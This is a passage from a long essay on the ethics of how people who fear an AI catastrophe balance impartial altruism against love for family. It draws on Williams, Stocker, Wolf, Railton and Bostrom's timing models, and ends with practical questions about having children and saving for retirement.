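The researchers tried two ways of changing this. They asked some people how likely the death of a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority, then asked the same about all of humanity. This lowered the median threshold for humanity from 20% to 9.5%, but it didn't raise extinction's rank among other issues. Other people took a 10-to-15-minute lesson in expected value. Most did well on the practice problems, but their priorities didn't change. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction was 5%, compared with 12% among those who had no lesson. Coleman and colleagues suggest that such priorities may be fairly fixed. If so, Soares's essay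 is probably most persuasive to people who already partly agree with it.

### Room for friends and family

Someone who accepts all of this still wants to have dinner with friends and put a child to bed. Yudkowsky's *Purchase Fuzzies and Utilons Separately* (2009) offers a way to make room for these things. A utilon is a unit of utility, and a fuzzy, according to LessWrong's *Fuzzies*, is a hypothetical unit of the warm feeling people get from believing they have done good.

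Yudkowsky once saw a parked car with its trunk wide open and rang the owner's doorbell. He already worked for a nonprofit, so he might have done more good by spending that minute on his job. He defends the act as a "selfish good deed", which restores his willpower and may keep his altruism from fading. To his surprise, such deeds still restore his willpower when he calls them selfish.

He therefore advises people to buy the two things separately. A new billionaire who wants fuzzies should find a poor student about to drop out of college, anonymously give her $10,000, and then spend at least 20 times as much on whichever charity has the highest expected utility per dollar, regardless of how that feels. A $10 million check to a breast cancer charity gives less joy than seeing one person's life turn around, and less benefit than the best charity would. Tomasik (2009), in *Yudkowsky on "Purchase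 Fuzzies and Utilons Separately"*, introduces the idea as a concession to human nature, because a utilitarian should in theory maximize with every cent, but people have tribal motives and finite empathy.

The essay is about giving and doesn't discuss friendship, but its reasoning extends easily to it. Suppose a safety researcher drops all her friends, works 60 hours a week and burns out after two years. At 50 weeks a year, she has worked 6,000 hours. If she keeps her friends, works 45 hours a week and lasts ten years, she works 22,500 hours. She then needs friendship to do the work, much as she needs sleep.

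Many people would object that friends shouldn't be valued only for helping her work. The argument also has a weakness on its own terms, because it depends on her timelines. If she expects the decisive moment in two years, she would work 6,000 hours on the frantic schedule and 4,500 on the humane one. The people most frightened of AI would therefore have the least reason to see their friends, unless exhaustion ruins the quality of their work well before the decisive moment.

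### Choosing a baseline

Another proposal, orthonormal's LessWrong post *Choosing the Zero Point* (2020), would change how people feel about the numbers without changing what they should do about them. Orthonormal had read many essays that called meat-eaters monsters, but the one that worked presented helping animals as a rare and promising opportunity. The post argues more generally that people treat the world they are used to as neutral, so learning of some vast, hidden suffering makes them feel they have suddenly dropped far below zero. They may then deny it, work without rest out of guilt, or despair of ever getting back to normal. Orthonormal suggests taking the world as it now appears to be as the new zero, so that any improvement counts as a gain.

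The mathematics permits this. Let U be a person's utility function, and let V = aU + b, where a is any positive number and b is any number at all. The expected value of V for any option is then a times the expected value of U, plus b. If option X beats option Y by some amount on U, it beats Y by a times that amount on V, and b cancels out. The best option is the same on both scales. (A negative a would reverse the order.)

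Suppose a woman has just come to believe that AI is dangerous, and she has three options. On her old scale, 0 is the safe world she thought she lived in.

| Option | Old scale | Add 100 | Then divide by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing about AI | −100 | 0 | 0 |
| Work steadily and keep weekends free | −90 | 10 | 1 |
| Work every waking hour (even chance of −80 or −110 on the old scale) | −95 | 5 | 0.5 |

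Steady work ranks first in every column, frantic work second and doing nothing last. But steady work still leaves her 90 points down on the old scale, while it puts her 10 points up on the new one.

One reader objected that this only holds for people who always choose the highest number, and that most people stop once things seem good enough. If the woman in the example is content with anything that isn't negative, she will keep working under the old scale but can do nothing under the new one. Orthonormal replied that people who are horrified by their own behavior tend to change it for a while and then find a way not to think about it, whereas those who feel rewarded carry on. The reader was unconvinced and saw the horror as part of who they were, rather than a way of motivating themselves that they could replace with a kinder one.

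The same reader did persuade orthonormal to change the baseline. If zero is fixed at today's world and bad things keep happening, everyone is soon in the negative again. Orthonormal now sets zero at how the world would go if a random person from a similar background were in your place. But this tempts people to think badly of their peers, and those with imposter syndrome will rate their peers too highly. The reader suggested comparing the world with one in which you don't exist.

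The scale matters as well as the zero point. Another LessWrong user imagined someone who had felt each life saved as +1 and then learned that he could save a million future lives in expectation. He can't feel +1,000,000, so the user suggested counting the million as +10 and a single life as 1/100,000. This doesn't change any of his choices, but if he applies the new scale to the people around him, he should hardly feel a friend's death. I doubt that anyone could live that way. Moving the zero is easier to live with, but it helps much more with guilt than with grief, because a mother who counts everything she does about AI as a gain would still lose her son in a catastrophe.

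### The emotional cost

People who hold the impartial view openly describe the guilt it can cause. One effective altruist writes that many friends in the movement feel acute guilt whenever they think they have spent their time badly, and guilt was among the most common difficulties in Greenberg's survey. In Soares's essay, Daniel does the multiplication "with growing horror" and ends up feeling that everything is his problem. This gives readers a good reason to feel guilty, but Soares soon tells them not to. He says that guilt seems a poor motivator in the long run, and that he would rather people joined the effort proudly.

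On LessWrong, someone advised worried readers to enjoy life while it lasts. Another user replied that this was advice to be selfish, and that many rationalists suffer immense stress because they believe in utilitarianism, "which preaches near zero selfishness". The user added that even a selfish person might have reason to accept being quite unhappy now. The user guessed that one person might have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making the critical contribution to AI safety, and might live a million years if all went well, which makes the expected gain 100 years of life. The user thought the growth of the field offered some relief, since people can step back more easily when they know that others will do similar work.

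Other replies try to make the view easier to bear. One reader of Soares can't get motivated by calls to prevent a catastrophe but works hard toward a vision of a wonderful future, and thinks people with either motivation will end up doing much the same things. Someone else pointed out that a utilitarian's own happiness counts as much as anybody's. That is true, but it is one person's happiness among eight billion. If an hour with her son gives a researcher and the boy 3 units of well-being in total, and an hour of her work would give strangers 5, a utilitarian would conclude that she should work. She can justify staying with him only if the hour makes her work better later, or if he counts for more than a stranger.

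## The case for concern that starts with particular people

Bernard Williams, a British moral philosopher, would have said that a researcher who justifies an hour with her son by its effect on her work is making a mistake. In his view, "He's my son" is reason enough, and anyone who looks for a further reason misunderstands what it is to love someone.

### The drowning wife

Williams took his example from Charles Fried, who in 1970 defended the principle that nobody's interests count for more just because of who they are. Fried admitted that it would be absurd to make a man flip a coin if he could save only one person, his wife or a stranger, and tried to explain why. In *Integration and Authority*, Smyth (2018) recounts Williams's reply that Fried should never have thought an explanation necessary. The wife might hope that her husband's whole motive was that she was his wife. If he was also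 thinking that it is permissible to save one's wife in situations like this, he had "one thought too many".

Williams was making a claim about character, as well as pointing out that an emergency leaves no time for philosophy. A moral theory can easily answer the point about time by telling people to train themselves to act without reflection, as lifeguards do, and the husband could have settled the question years earlier. But Williams also thought that having a character means that there are some things one simply has to do, and that a person with no such dispositions doesn't really care about anything. He argued that without deep attachments, people wouldn't have enough reason to go on living, let alone to follow an impartial morality. So if people need moral permission before acting on any attachment, morality weakens the attachments that give them a reason to follow it.

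Smyth thinks Williams went too far in rejecting any theoretical defense of the husband, since it is not absurd to ask why a good husband is good. The harder problem is finding a defense the husband could believe and live by while still loving his wife in the ordinary way.

Troy Jollimore goes further than Williams. Futility Closet's *The Drowning Wife* (2019) quotes his view that the wife's danger should drive everything else from her husband's mind. It also quotes Raja Halwani, who thinks this sounds terrible. Halwani seems right, because if the fastest way to reach her is to steer the boat over two other swimmers, the husband ought to notice them.

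### The dutiful visitor

Michael Stocker's best-known example is an ordinary hospital visit. You are bored and lonely after a long illness when Smith comes all the way across town to see you. When you thank him, he says he only did what he thought was his duty. You gradually realize that he means it, and the visit becomes worth much less to you.

Stocker (1976), in *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, argues that people should be moved by what they value and value what moves them. Friendship makes this difficult for an impartial theory. Suppose the theory implies that Smith should visit because the visit will do the most good. If he comes for that reason, he isn't there for your sake, and much of the good is lost. If he comes for your sake, he does the good, but his motive is no longer the reason that he believes justifies the visit. He can either keep his motives and reasons together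 and be a poor friend, or be a good friend and live with the split. (Stocker's title uses "schizophrenia" loosely for this split, not for the illness.)

People do live with a split between what motivates them and what justifies their actions. A surgeon may operate mainly because she finds the work fascinating, while the justification is the patient's health. But the patient only needs her skill, whereas a friend wants the concern itself. An altruist who treats friends as a source of fuzzies to keep going therefore fails to give them what they want. If they found out, they would feel much as you did about Smith.

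### Wolf's saints

Williams and Stocker write about love, while Wolf (1982), in *Moral Saints*, asks more broadly whether anyone should want to be as morally good as possible. She imagines two such people. The Loving Saint is happy only when making others happy, so he gladly gives up his fishing trip. The Rational Saint wants what most people want but sacrifices it out of duty. Neither reads Victorian novels, plays the oboe or works on his backhand, because both give that time to people who need it more.

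An Olympic swimmer also gives up a great deal, and many people admire her for it. Wolf thinks the saint's sacrifice happens differently. The swimmer gives things up because her passion for her sport is stronger than her other desires. The saint's wish to be as good as possible governs all other desires, so the saint can keep playing the oboe only as long as that does the most good. If the Loving Saint can drop what he enjoys that easily, Wolf suspects he never loved it. She also thinks people ought to admire wit, taste and skill, so there are good reasons, not just excuses, for refusing to become a saint.

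Wolf argues that morality isn't the only standpoint from which to judge a life, and that "a person may be perfectly wonderful without being perfectly moral." She doesn't conclude that utilitarianism is false, and she concedes that whatever happiness a fuller life brings to a utilitarian and the people nearby is "pathetically small" beside what the same effort could do for the sick and starving.

Adams (1984), in *Saints*, objects that real saints are nothing like Wolf's. People found them intensely interesting, and many left everything to follow them. Saint Francis, for all his asceticism, had joys that other people never know. Adams thinks Wolf's saints are dull because she defined sainthood purely as a commitment to morality. This is a fair point about Saint Francis, but it applies less to the effective altruists who feel guilty whenever they spend an evening badly.

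Short timelines make Wolf's argument harder to apply. Wolf judges whole lives, so an oboist who stops playing for two years to deal with an emergency hasn't become a saint in Wolf's sense. But if the oboist expects humanity to end after those two years, she is giving up music for what she believes is the rest of her life.

### A husband who loves without calculating

Peter Railton agrees with much of this but still thinks that consequences decide what is right. His *Alienation, Consequentialism, and the Demands of Morality* (1984) describes two devoted husbands. When a friend praises John's care for his wife, Anne, John explains that people should help when they are especially well placed to, that he knows her needs better than anyone, and that life would be awful if people didn't take special care of those they love. This is all true, but Anne would have reason to be hurt by it. Juan, asked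 about his wife, Linda, says that he loves her and that it means a lot to him to do things for her. He brings up consequences only when the friend presses him about needier people, and then says that the world is better when couples can be this close and that people who try to save it alone burn out.

Consequentialism is the view that the right act is the one with the best results. Railton points out that people can judge acts by this standard without using it to choose them. He compares Juan to a tennis player who was so obsessed with winning that he played badly. The player won more after a coach told him to care about the game itself and he learned to do so. He would have given up the new approach if his results had got worse, but on the court he is absorbed in the play. Juan likewise acts for Linda's sake without calculating, but he would change how he lived if he came to think it was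 morally indefensible. Railton calls this a counterfactual condition because it concerns what Juan would do if things were different.

In Railton's harder version of the case, Juan and Linda live apart and meet every other week. One week she seems low, and he makes an extra trip, although he knows the fare would do more good if he gave it to Oxfam to dig a well in a drought-stricken village. Railton says that Juan does the wrong thing but may still have the best character available to him. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that Juan does 100 units of good in a year that includes the trip, and could have done 105 by staying home. Only a less devoted Juan would have stayed home, and that Juan would be more cynical and self-centered and do only 80 units. A consequentialist should then want Juan to be the kind of man who makes the trip.

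This helps the researcher more than the advice to seek warm feelings separately from doing the most good, because she can love her son for his own sake and still be a consistent consequentialist.

### What the partialist says back

Wolf had partly answered this two years earlier. She wrote that passions one is always ready to give up are weak and rather peculiar. Cocking and Oakley (1995) make a more exact objection to Railton. They accept that Juan isn't thinking about the general good when he is with Linda, but they think that what a relationship is depends partly on the conditions that govern it. A colleague who really enjoys your company but would drop you if you stopped being useful to his career isn't quite your friend, even if he never thinks about his career when you have dinner together. Juan's motives are far nobler, but Linda's place in his life also depends on something outside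 the marriage.

Railton replies that every commitment has conditions. For example, people drift apart when one of them moves away. A man can be devoted to both his wife and his child for their own sakes, though at most one of them can come first when their needs conflict. So the strength of a commitment is separate from whether one holds it for its own sake. Railton also thinks couples who refuse to look beyond themselves lose something, because they cut themselves off from the rest of the world.

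That is a reasonable defense of Juan in ordinary times. But Railton says that how much the morality he defends disrupts a person's life depends on how bad the world is, how others act, and how much that person can do. Someone who thinks AI will probably kill everyone soon, that few people are trying to prevent it, and that her own work might help has all three reasons to think her work should now come before her family. Railton adds that people can't bring about change unless their lives are bearable in the meantime. As with burnout, this gives her less reason to limit her work the sooner she expects the end.

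The account also fits parents less well than husbands, because Railton calls the commitment of parent to child remarkably non-contingent. He could still say that the world goes best when parents would never give up that commitment, even though they sometimes act wrongly as a result. A partialist would agree that such parents are good but deny that a mother acts wrongly by putting her son to bed. Samuel Scheffler proposed a compromise, under which people may always do what is best overall but don't always have to, so the mother could stay with a clear conscience. Williams would presumably have answered that a mother who checks whether she is permitted to stay has had one thought too many.

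### The same argument among effective altruists

Some effective altruists came to this dispute through exhaustion. Tyler Alterman, an early organizer in the movement, tried to devote his whole life to doing the most good, until his health and morale failed. In *Effective altruism in the garden of ends* (2022), he describes looking for an outside authority that required him to live this way and finding none. The demand came from his own wish to see other people flourish. But he also wished to love and to dance, and he could no longer see why one wish should take priority over the others. When a reader disagreed, he asked whether his belief that altruism was valuable hadn't come from his own existing values in the first place.

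This argument works only against people who share his starting point. Someone who believes in moral truths that don't depend on anyone's wishes will say that he looked for moral reasons in the wrong place. Even if all his aims come from his own wishes, they needn't be equally important to him. But he does show that a person who rejects outside moral authority can't appeal to it to explain why friendship must always be justified by its effects on strangers.

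Alterman would like communities to look after their members while working on the world's problems, so that the two aims compete less. One of his readers worried that brilliant young people who burn out in despair make altruism look like a life of suffering and put others off. The reader admitted that someone who expected AGI within a few years might not care about this, but suspected that people devoted to one another's whole lives might also trust each other more in a crisis.

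Spencer Greenberg, whose survey found guilt and burnout to be common among people who work on global problems, has built a philosophy of life called valuism on a similar idea. It centers on intrinsic values, the things a person values for their own sake, as people usually value a daughter's happiness but not money. In his talk *Value traps and how to avoid them*, Greenberg (2018) argued that most people have several intrinsic values and don't know what all of them are. Valuists try to identify theirs and then produce as much of what they value as possible. Under this philosophy, people don't have to justify loving a brother by showing that it reduces suffering elsewhere.

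Greenberg and Ace think effective altruists are especially likely to take one important value and neglect the rest. They say this often leaves people unhappy and means they produce less of what they value. They base these claims on experience, not measurement. Greenberg also told 80,000 Hours that people have dozens of drives, such as wanting their community to accept them, and that reasoning works among these drives without overriding them. His interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, had believed she worked hard purely for impact, but noticed that she also wanted people to admire her for it.

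A valuist starts from his or her own values, whereas a utilitarian who wants to satisfy preferences counts everyone's equally, so valuism is not just utilitarianism with a longer list of good things. Because it starts from each person's own values, it can't show that anyone ought to favor particular people. It would change nothing for a person whose only intrinsic value really was the welfare of all. It is most useful to someone who values her son for his own sake but has been pretending otherwise.

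Whether any of this counts as effective altruism depends partly on how the term is defined. Berg observes in *Effective Altruism* that the movement has mostly limited itself to the impartial good, although people also value art and community even when they know these contribute little to it. Under that definition, Alterman's dancing isn't effective altruism, though it is compatible with being an effective altruist.

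Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on AI catastrophe, see no real tension between concern for loved ones and concern for all. On the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), *Why don’t you care about the values of any entities other than humans?* responds to the objection that smarter machines might deserve to replace humanity. Most people, they write, have no such objection and "just don't want themselves or their families or their friends to be killed". Yudkowsky and Soares describe their own values as cosmopolitan, and they care about any minds that humanity might one day build or meet. But they think backing off from superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) would both protect their loved ones and improve the prospects for the distant future. This gives people with either kind of concern a good reason to support the same policy,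 but it doesn't settle how a researcher who already supports it should divide their time between work and family.

### How other people judge the impartial

In *The Costs of Being Consequentialist* (2018), Jim Everett and colleagues ran four studies with 2,086 participants in all. Some participants read about a person who had to choose between helping a relative and doing more good for strangers, for example by giving money to a grandson or to a charity that fights malaria. They rated people who chose the relative as more moral and trustworthy than those who chose the strangers, and preferred them as a friend, spouse or boss, but not as a political leader.

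*What We Owe to Family* (2020), by Ryan McManus, Max Kleiman-Weiner and Liane Young, explains part of this pattern. Participants read about characters who helped either a stranger or a relative. They thought better of those who helped a stranger, unless the character had to choose between the two, in which case they thought worse of those who chose the stranger. Participants seemed to be judging whether the character had met an obligation. Helping a stranger earns extra credit because nobody expects it, but not if a relative is left without help. When the character held a position that required impartiality, participants again thought better of those who chose the stranger.

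In *Biased Benevolence* (2022), Kyle Fiore Law and colleagues described characters who did more good by helping socially distant people, but used resources that could have helped someone closer. Participants found this less acceptable when it came at the expense of someone close. They also expected the helper's relationships to be worse, which made them less willing to cooperate with the helper. The effect remained when everyone who needed help was equally far away in miles, so physical distance can't explain it.

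These participants were judging characters in short stories, and popular opinion doesn't settle what is right. Railton could even use the results to support his own view, since a consequentialist whom nobody trusts will do less good. Still, the results suggest that friends who admire a safety researcher for working weekends may think less of her if they learn that work made her miss her father's operation.

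### Selfish, partial, person-affecting

None of the characters who helped a relative kept the money for themselves. Yet people who worry about AI often call any concern for family selfish, and they also confuse it with the person-affecting view, on which future generations don't count. Selfish people give extra weight to themselves, while people with partial concern give extra weight to those they are close to. The person-affecting view doesn't require either. Someone can hold one of these attitudes without the others.

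| What the person most wants to prevent | Selfish | Partial | Person-affecting |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own death, whatever happens to anyone else | Yes | No | Can't tell |
| Her son's death, even at the cost of her own life | No | Yes | Can't tell |
| The deaths of eight billion living people, all equally important, with no weight on descendants who would never exist | No | No | Yes |
| The end of his family, including great-grandchildren who may never be born | No | Yes | No |

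Williams, Stocker and Wolf argue for leaving room to care about particular people and things. They give no reason to think that the loss of future generations is small, and Scheffler argues that people care more than they realize about strangers not yet born. So the mother isn't contradicting herself when she calls the loss of the whole future the worst part of a catastrophe but grieves most for her son. She can judge the loss of the future to be larger than the loss of her son and still have a special tie to him.

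It can be hard to tell whether one's own feelings are selfish or partial to a loved one. Imagining that everyone would die together slightly eases her fear of her husband's death, but not her fear for her son. Perhaps she partly dreads having to live without her husband, which she wouldn't have to do if she died too. She fears that her son won't get to grow up, and her own death wouldn't change that.

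## Choices on which the two kinds of concern disagree

A mother who fears mainly for her son and an altruist who thinks of trillions of future people can usually sign the same petition. Both want governments and companies to lower the risk of an AI catastrophe, even if they don't think the risk is high. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) lists p(doom) estimates that prominent people gave before September's headlines: 10% to 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, up to 20% from Elon Musk, and 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. At 10%, the expected number of deaths among the eight billion people now alive is 800 million. For the mother, it means a 10% chance of losing her son, which is much higher than the risk that leads her to put him in a car seat every morning.

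Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, notes that extinction would be a disaster even if future generations didn't matter morally, because the average living person would lose about 40 years of life. He considers this loss comparable to the harm from world poverty, hunger and disease, so on this view preventing extinction is very important but not overriding.

The agreement lasts until safety costs something. If safer AI means later AI, the altruist and the mother lose different things by waiting.

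### Ten million years of delay

Bostrom argues that someone who wants to maximize the good of everyone who might ever live should put safety far ahead of speed in settling space. He estimates that each second of delay in settling the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, would lose more than 10 trillion possible lives, assuming that 10 billion people could live around each of its roughly 10^13 stars. But galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of a few decades would lose only a tiny fraction of all possible lives, while extinction would lose all of them. Bostrom calculates that lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years.

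Suppose a good future would last a billion years, all equally valuable, and humanity has a 50% chance of reaching it. The expected length is 500 million years. If a delay of d years raises the chance to 51%, the expected length becomes 0.51 × (1,000,000,000 − d), which is longer if d is less than about 19.6 million. If the delay instead raises the chance from 99% to 100%, the limit is exactly 10 million years.

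This argument assumes that possible people count as much as actual ones, that their lives would be worth living, and that the far future matters about as much as next year, though Bostrom says a little discounting would make no difference. It also assumes that waiting is safe, which is harder to believe. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance per century of destroying itself in some other way, and only advanced AI could end that danger. Two centuries of waiting would reduce the 51% to 0.51 × 0.99 × 0.99, or just under 50%, so the delay would gain nothing.

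An effective altruist who modeled this trade-off in 2021 was surprised by how easily an AI risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. For example, suppose other dangers total 0.1% a year and research removes a twentieth of the remaining AI risk each year. Once the AI risk falls to 2%, another year of research removes 0.1 percentage points, which just offsets the other dangers of that year. So even people who count all future generations have reason to stop waiting eventually, though usually much later than people who count only the living.

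### An operation for people who are already dying

Anyone who counts only people now alive has to consider that those people may die of old age before the good future arrives. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) takes this person-affecting view and counts every living person equally. Yudkowsky and Soares say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure their diseases and reverse aging. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation.

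His simplest model offers a choice between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. The average person has about 40 years left. In the model, a successful launch gives everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, and so a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone at once, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is more than 40, so any risk below 97% is acceptable by this measure. With 1,000 years instead of 1,400, the limit is 96%. His formula also allows for a better quality of life after a launch.

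| Life expectancy if the launch succeeds | Highest acceptable risk if life is as good as now | Highest acceptable risk if life is twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 67% |
| 200 years | 80% | 90% |
| 1,000 years | 96% | 98% |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 99% |

The mother gets nearly the same answer if she counts only her son. If he can expect another 75 years, the limit for him is 1 − 75/1,400, or about 95%. Few parents would take that gamble, and refusing it isn't necessarily irrational.

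They may care less about distant years. Bostrom also considers people who value each year 3% less than the one before. By his formulas, they should refuse any risk above 44% if the choice is between now and never. He considers people who dislike gambling with their lives, too, since few would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die on the spot.

A parent might also think that reaching 70 matters far more than anything that comes later. Bostrom calls this the "full cup" view and agrees that it would justify much longer delays. The mother whose worst fear is that her son won't grow up seems to feel something similar. Bostrom thinks the view is mistaken, because life after 70 seems less valuable mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds of whom would give up at most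 one month of a remaining year to spend the rest in excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people want to go on living, but it does little to show that a sixth century of life would be worth as much as growing up.

People could also delay launching AI while researchers make it safer, so Bostrom asks how long they should wait. In his basic model, people have a 2.5% chance of dying each year, and the AI risk shrinks by a fixed fraction each year, say a tenth. If the risk is now 50%, the first year of waiting lowers it by five points, and the best wait is about nine years, until the risk is down to 19%. If the risk is now 10%, it is best to launch at once. An immediate launch would leave 90 people in every 100 alive, on average, while a year's wait would leave 88.7, because 2.5 would die in the meantime and the launch would still carry a 9% risk.

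This makes waiting look worse than it is. About 170,000 people die each day, or 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8% of the world's population. The model's 2.5% is too high for the near future because most deaths come in old age and most people alive are not yet old. At the real death rate, waiting a year leaves 90.3 of every 100 people alive, which is slightly better than launching at once.

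In Bostrom's more detailed models, it is often best to pause for a few months or years after AGI exists but before its general release, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He doesn't recommend a policy, and he lists many ways a pause could backfire, such as driving the work into secret military programs. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, he added that he had left out the analysis of future generations' interests and that it might never get done.

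One reader objected that the simple model would also approve of killing 97% of people for certain so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years. The average would be 0.03 × 1,400 = 42 years, which is more than 40. Almost everyone would call this monstrous. Yet if a lottery chose the survivors, each person would have the same odds as in Bostrom's gamble, and humanity would be sure to survive. This is a strong objection to any view that only adds up years of life. Olle Häggström, a 58-year-old Swedish mathematician, finds the case for speeding up AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although by Bostrom's reasoning his age should make him more impatient than his students.

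Partial concern adds a further complication, because members of a family can have opposite interests. Suppose a woman has an eight-year-old son and an 80-year-old mother, and waiting ten years would cut the risk from 20% to 10%. The boy's chance of surviving the launch would rise from 80% to about 90%. His grandmother's would fall from 80% to 36%, because she has perhaps a 40% chance of living to 90. Bostrom thinks such loyalties roughly cancel out across the population, since people love their parents as well as their children. But they don't for a woman whose parents are dead, and many grandmothers would gladly wait for a grandchild's sake.

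### A future without people

*Astronomical Waste* compares a universe full of happy lives with an empty one. Another effective altruist points out that an AI catastrophe might not leave the universe empty. An asteroid that killed all complex life would leave nobody to build anything, but AIs that killed everyone could still settle the galaxies. If those AIs were conscious and lived well, a strict utilitarian, who counts every being's welfare equally, would have no obvious reason to prefer a human future to theirs. The writer suspects that most people who call for delay on utilitarian grounds are really attached to the human species, and compares AIs replacing humans to each generation replacing the last.

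Extinction would still be terrible for the people it killed, so on this account concern for the living is the stronger reason to oppose it. But the living could also benefit from new medicine. The writer therefore thinks that people who put the risk below about 15% should want AI sooner, and that delay makes sense for those who put it above about 50%.

Critics replied that AIs might not matter morally at all, or might care about none of the things people care about. One simply said that he values human civilization above an AI civilization that killed everyone. The writer answered that AIs might just as easily be better than people by utilitarian standards, and that it is best to suspend judgment when so little is known.

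Suspending judgment is difficult with numbers this large. If the expected value of an AI future were even 1% lower than that of a human one, the loss over a billion years would equal the value of 10 million years of the human future, and a strict utilitarian should accept a delay of that length to avoid it. If it were 1% higher, the same utilitarian should welcome humanity's replacement. Most people would find that appalling, which suggests that their objection to extinction isn't only about the total amount of good.

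### Having children

Few people can influence when superintelligence arrives, but anyone who expects it soon has to decide how to live in the meantime, including whether to have children. Julia Wise, an effective altruist in Boston with three children, wrote about this in *Raising children on the eve of AI* (2024). She mentions that a friend's parents asked their priest in the 1980s whether it was right to have a child under the threat of nuclear war, and he said yes. Wise thinks it is better to have a reasonably happy life that ends early than never to be born. Most children seem to her to enjoy life from about the age of one, so she thinks even 5 or 10 more years would be well worth having. Her older children told her they were glad to be alive even if humans don't last much longer. She admits that her view assumes the worst outcome is death, and that she hasn't thought through futures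 in which people survive and suffer.

A utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare can count a future child's happy years as a gain. On the person-affecting view, those years give the parents no reason to have the child, though the parents may still want a child for their own sake.

People sometimes point out that parents in past centuries had children knowing that many would die young. One LessWrong user replied that smallpox killed children separately, whereas AI would kill them all together. If each of three children has a separate 50% chance of dying, the parents have a 12.5% chance of losing all three. If the children would all live or die together, the chance of losing all three is 50%, and so is the chance of losing none. A parent might distinguish between the two cases even though an impartial sum doesn't, since the expected number of survivors is 1.5 in both.

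Wise treats the effect on a parent's work as a separate question. She accepts that people who think their work could change how AI turns out may care more about that work, and that they may make personal decisions as they like. She doubts theories that parenthood makes people, especially mothers, more productive. But she thinks it would be corrosive if going without children became a sign of dedication.

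Her own changes are modest. She is trying to be "more grasshopper, less ant", with more hugs and more travel, even when the children miss school for it. They still go to school, partly because the pandemic convinced her that they wouldn't be happier at home. Preparing them for ordinary careers feels to her like training blacksmiths in 1750, before the factories came. But that training would have stayed useful for a long time, and she doesn't want to be a crackpot whose children are unready for a normal future. She and her husband have grown more concerned about their children as AI progress has sped up, according to *The Techno Optimist's Guide to Future-Proofing Your Child* (Wallace, 2025).

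The heads of AI companies have also been asked about having children. According to Digital Today, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called it a wonderful idea. Amodei said there was too much uncertainty to give a satisfying answer and advised, "Just do what you were going to do."

In September 2026 the question reached parents outside these communities. *Parents confront a new fear* (Shammas, 2026) describes Molly Kinder reading the warnings on her way home from taking her children to school. *Майките срещу AI*, a Bulgarian version of the story published by Vesti.bg, adds that Kinder, who studies the effects of AI on jobs, cleared her morning to write about her fear. Liz Black, a writer near Philadelphia, had hesitated to have a child because of climate change, but decided to have one after finding a note in which her late mother had written that life is worth repeating. Her son is now three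 and a half, and the danger from AI has become a quiet, constant worry for her. Both women were already mothers when the warnings spread, so their stories can't show whether the belief discourages people from having children.

### Saving for old age

Paying into a pension means giving up money now for a future that may not come. Suppose a 35-year-old woman thinks there is a 3% chance of catastrophe every year. Her chance of getting through the next 30 years without one is then 40% (0.97^30). At 1% a year it would be 74%, and at 10% only 4%.

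One effective altruist suggests estimating the chance that AI won't have transformed the world by the time you retire, and saving that percentage of what you would normally save. If the woman treats her 40% as that chance, she will save $4,000 a year instead of $10,000. With a return of 5% above inflation, she would have about $266,000 at 65 instead of $664,000. This rule is flawed because a risk of catastrophe makes her less likely to need a pension but doesn't reduce how much she will need if she lives. It may be better to treat the risk as lowering her rate of interest. Money that grows by 5% a year but has a 3% chance each year of becoming worthless grows in expectation by a factor of 1.05 × 0.97 = 1.0185, or just under 2% a year, and plenty of people save for old age at similar rates.

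*Rational retirement plans*, a LessWrong post, argues that money saved for 20 years or more will be worth almost nothing whatever happens. Savings are useless if everyone dies, and if superintelligence goes well, a dollar will buy so much happiness that extra dollars will hardly matter. Musk gives only the hopeful half of this argument. He expects AI to create a world of abundance, Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*. Someone who follows this advice is betting that superintelligence will come in time and that its benefits will reach people who own nothing. By contrast, one father who replied to Wise expects work to lose its value and wants to leave his children a nest egg, because they may have no other way to get ahead.

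Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI: Practical Advice for the Worried* (2023), thinks a catastrophe is very likely but tells readers to keep saving mostly as they otherwise would. His general advice is to choose plans that also work if the world goes on. He argues that normal life is worth living, that a normal future could still happen, and that people who aren't ready for one will feel the stress now, as will those who love them. He thinks living as if there were no tomorrow can be fun for a week or a month but soon feels empty. He adds that people who live this way find it hard to admit a mistake because they have staked everything on being right.

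He applies the same test to debt. Someone who takes out a loan due in 2033 gains little if they prepare to repay it, and will be in serious trouble if they don't and life is still normal in 2033. He makes an exception for mortgages.

Saving too little is a much worse mistake than saving too much. If the woman saves $10,000 a year and everyone dies after three years, she has missed out on $30,000 worth of holidays. If she saves nothing and the world goes on, she may be poor for 20 years or more. Someone who is almost certain of catastrophe within a few years could still prefer the holidays, but very few forecasts justify that much confidence.

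Some well-known people have nevertheless stopped paying into pensions. Marketplace's *How AI true believers are preparing for an economic revolution* (2023) reports that Dan Hendrycks, a safety researcher then in his late 20s, put nothing into his retirement account because he wanted access to his money in a disaster. Mowshowitz answers that Americans can empty such an account in about a week for a 10% penalty plus tax. *The AI Doomers Are Getting Doomier* (Wong, 2025) reports that Nate Soares doesn't save for retirement either, because he doesn't expect the world to be around. Mowshowitz recalls that the RAND Corporation staff who planned for nuclear war also didn't save, because they didn't expect to live long enough.

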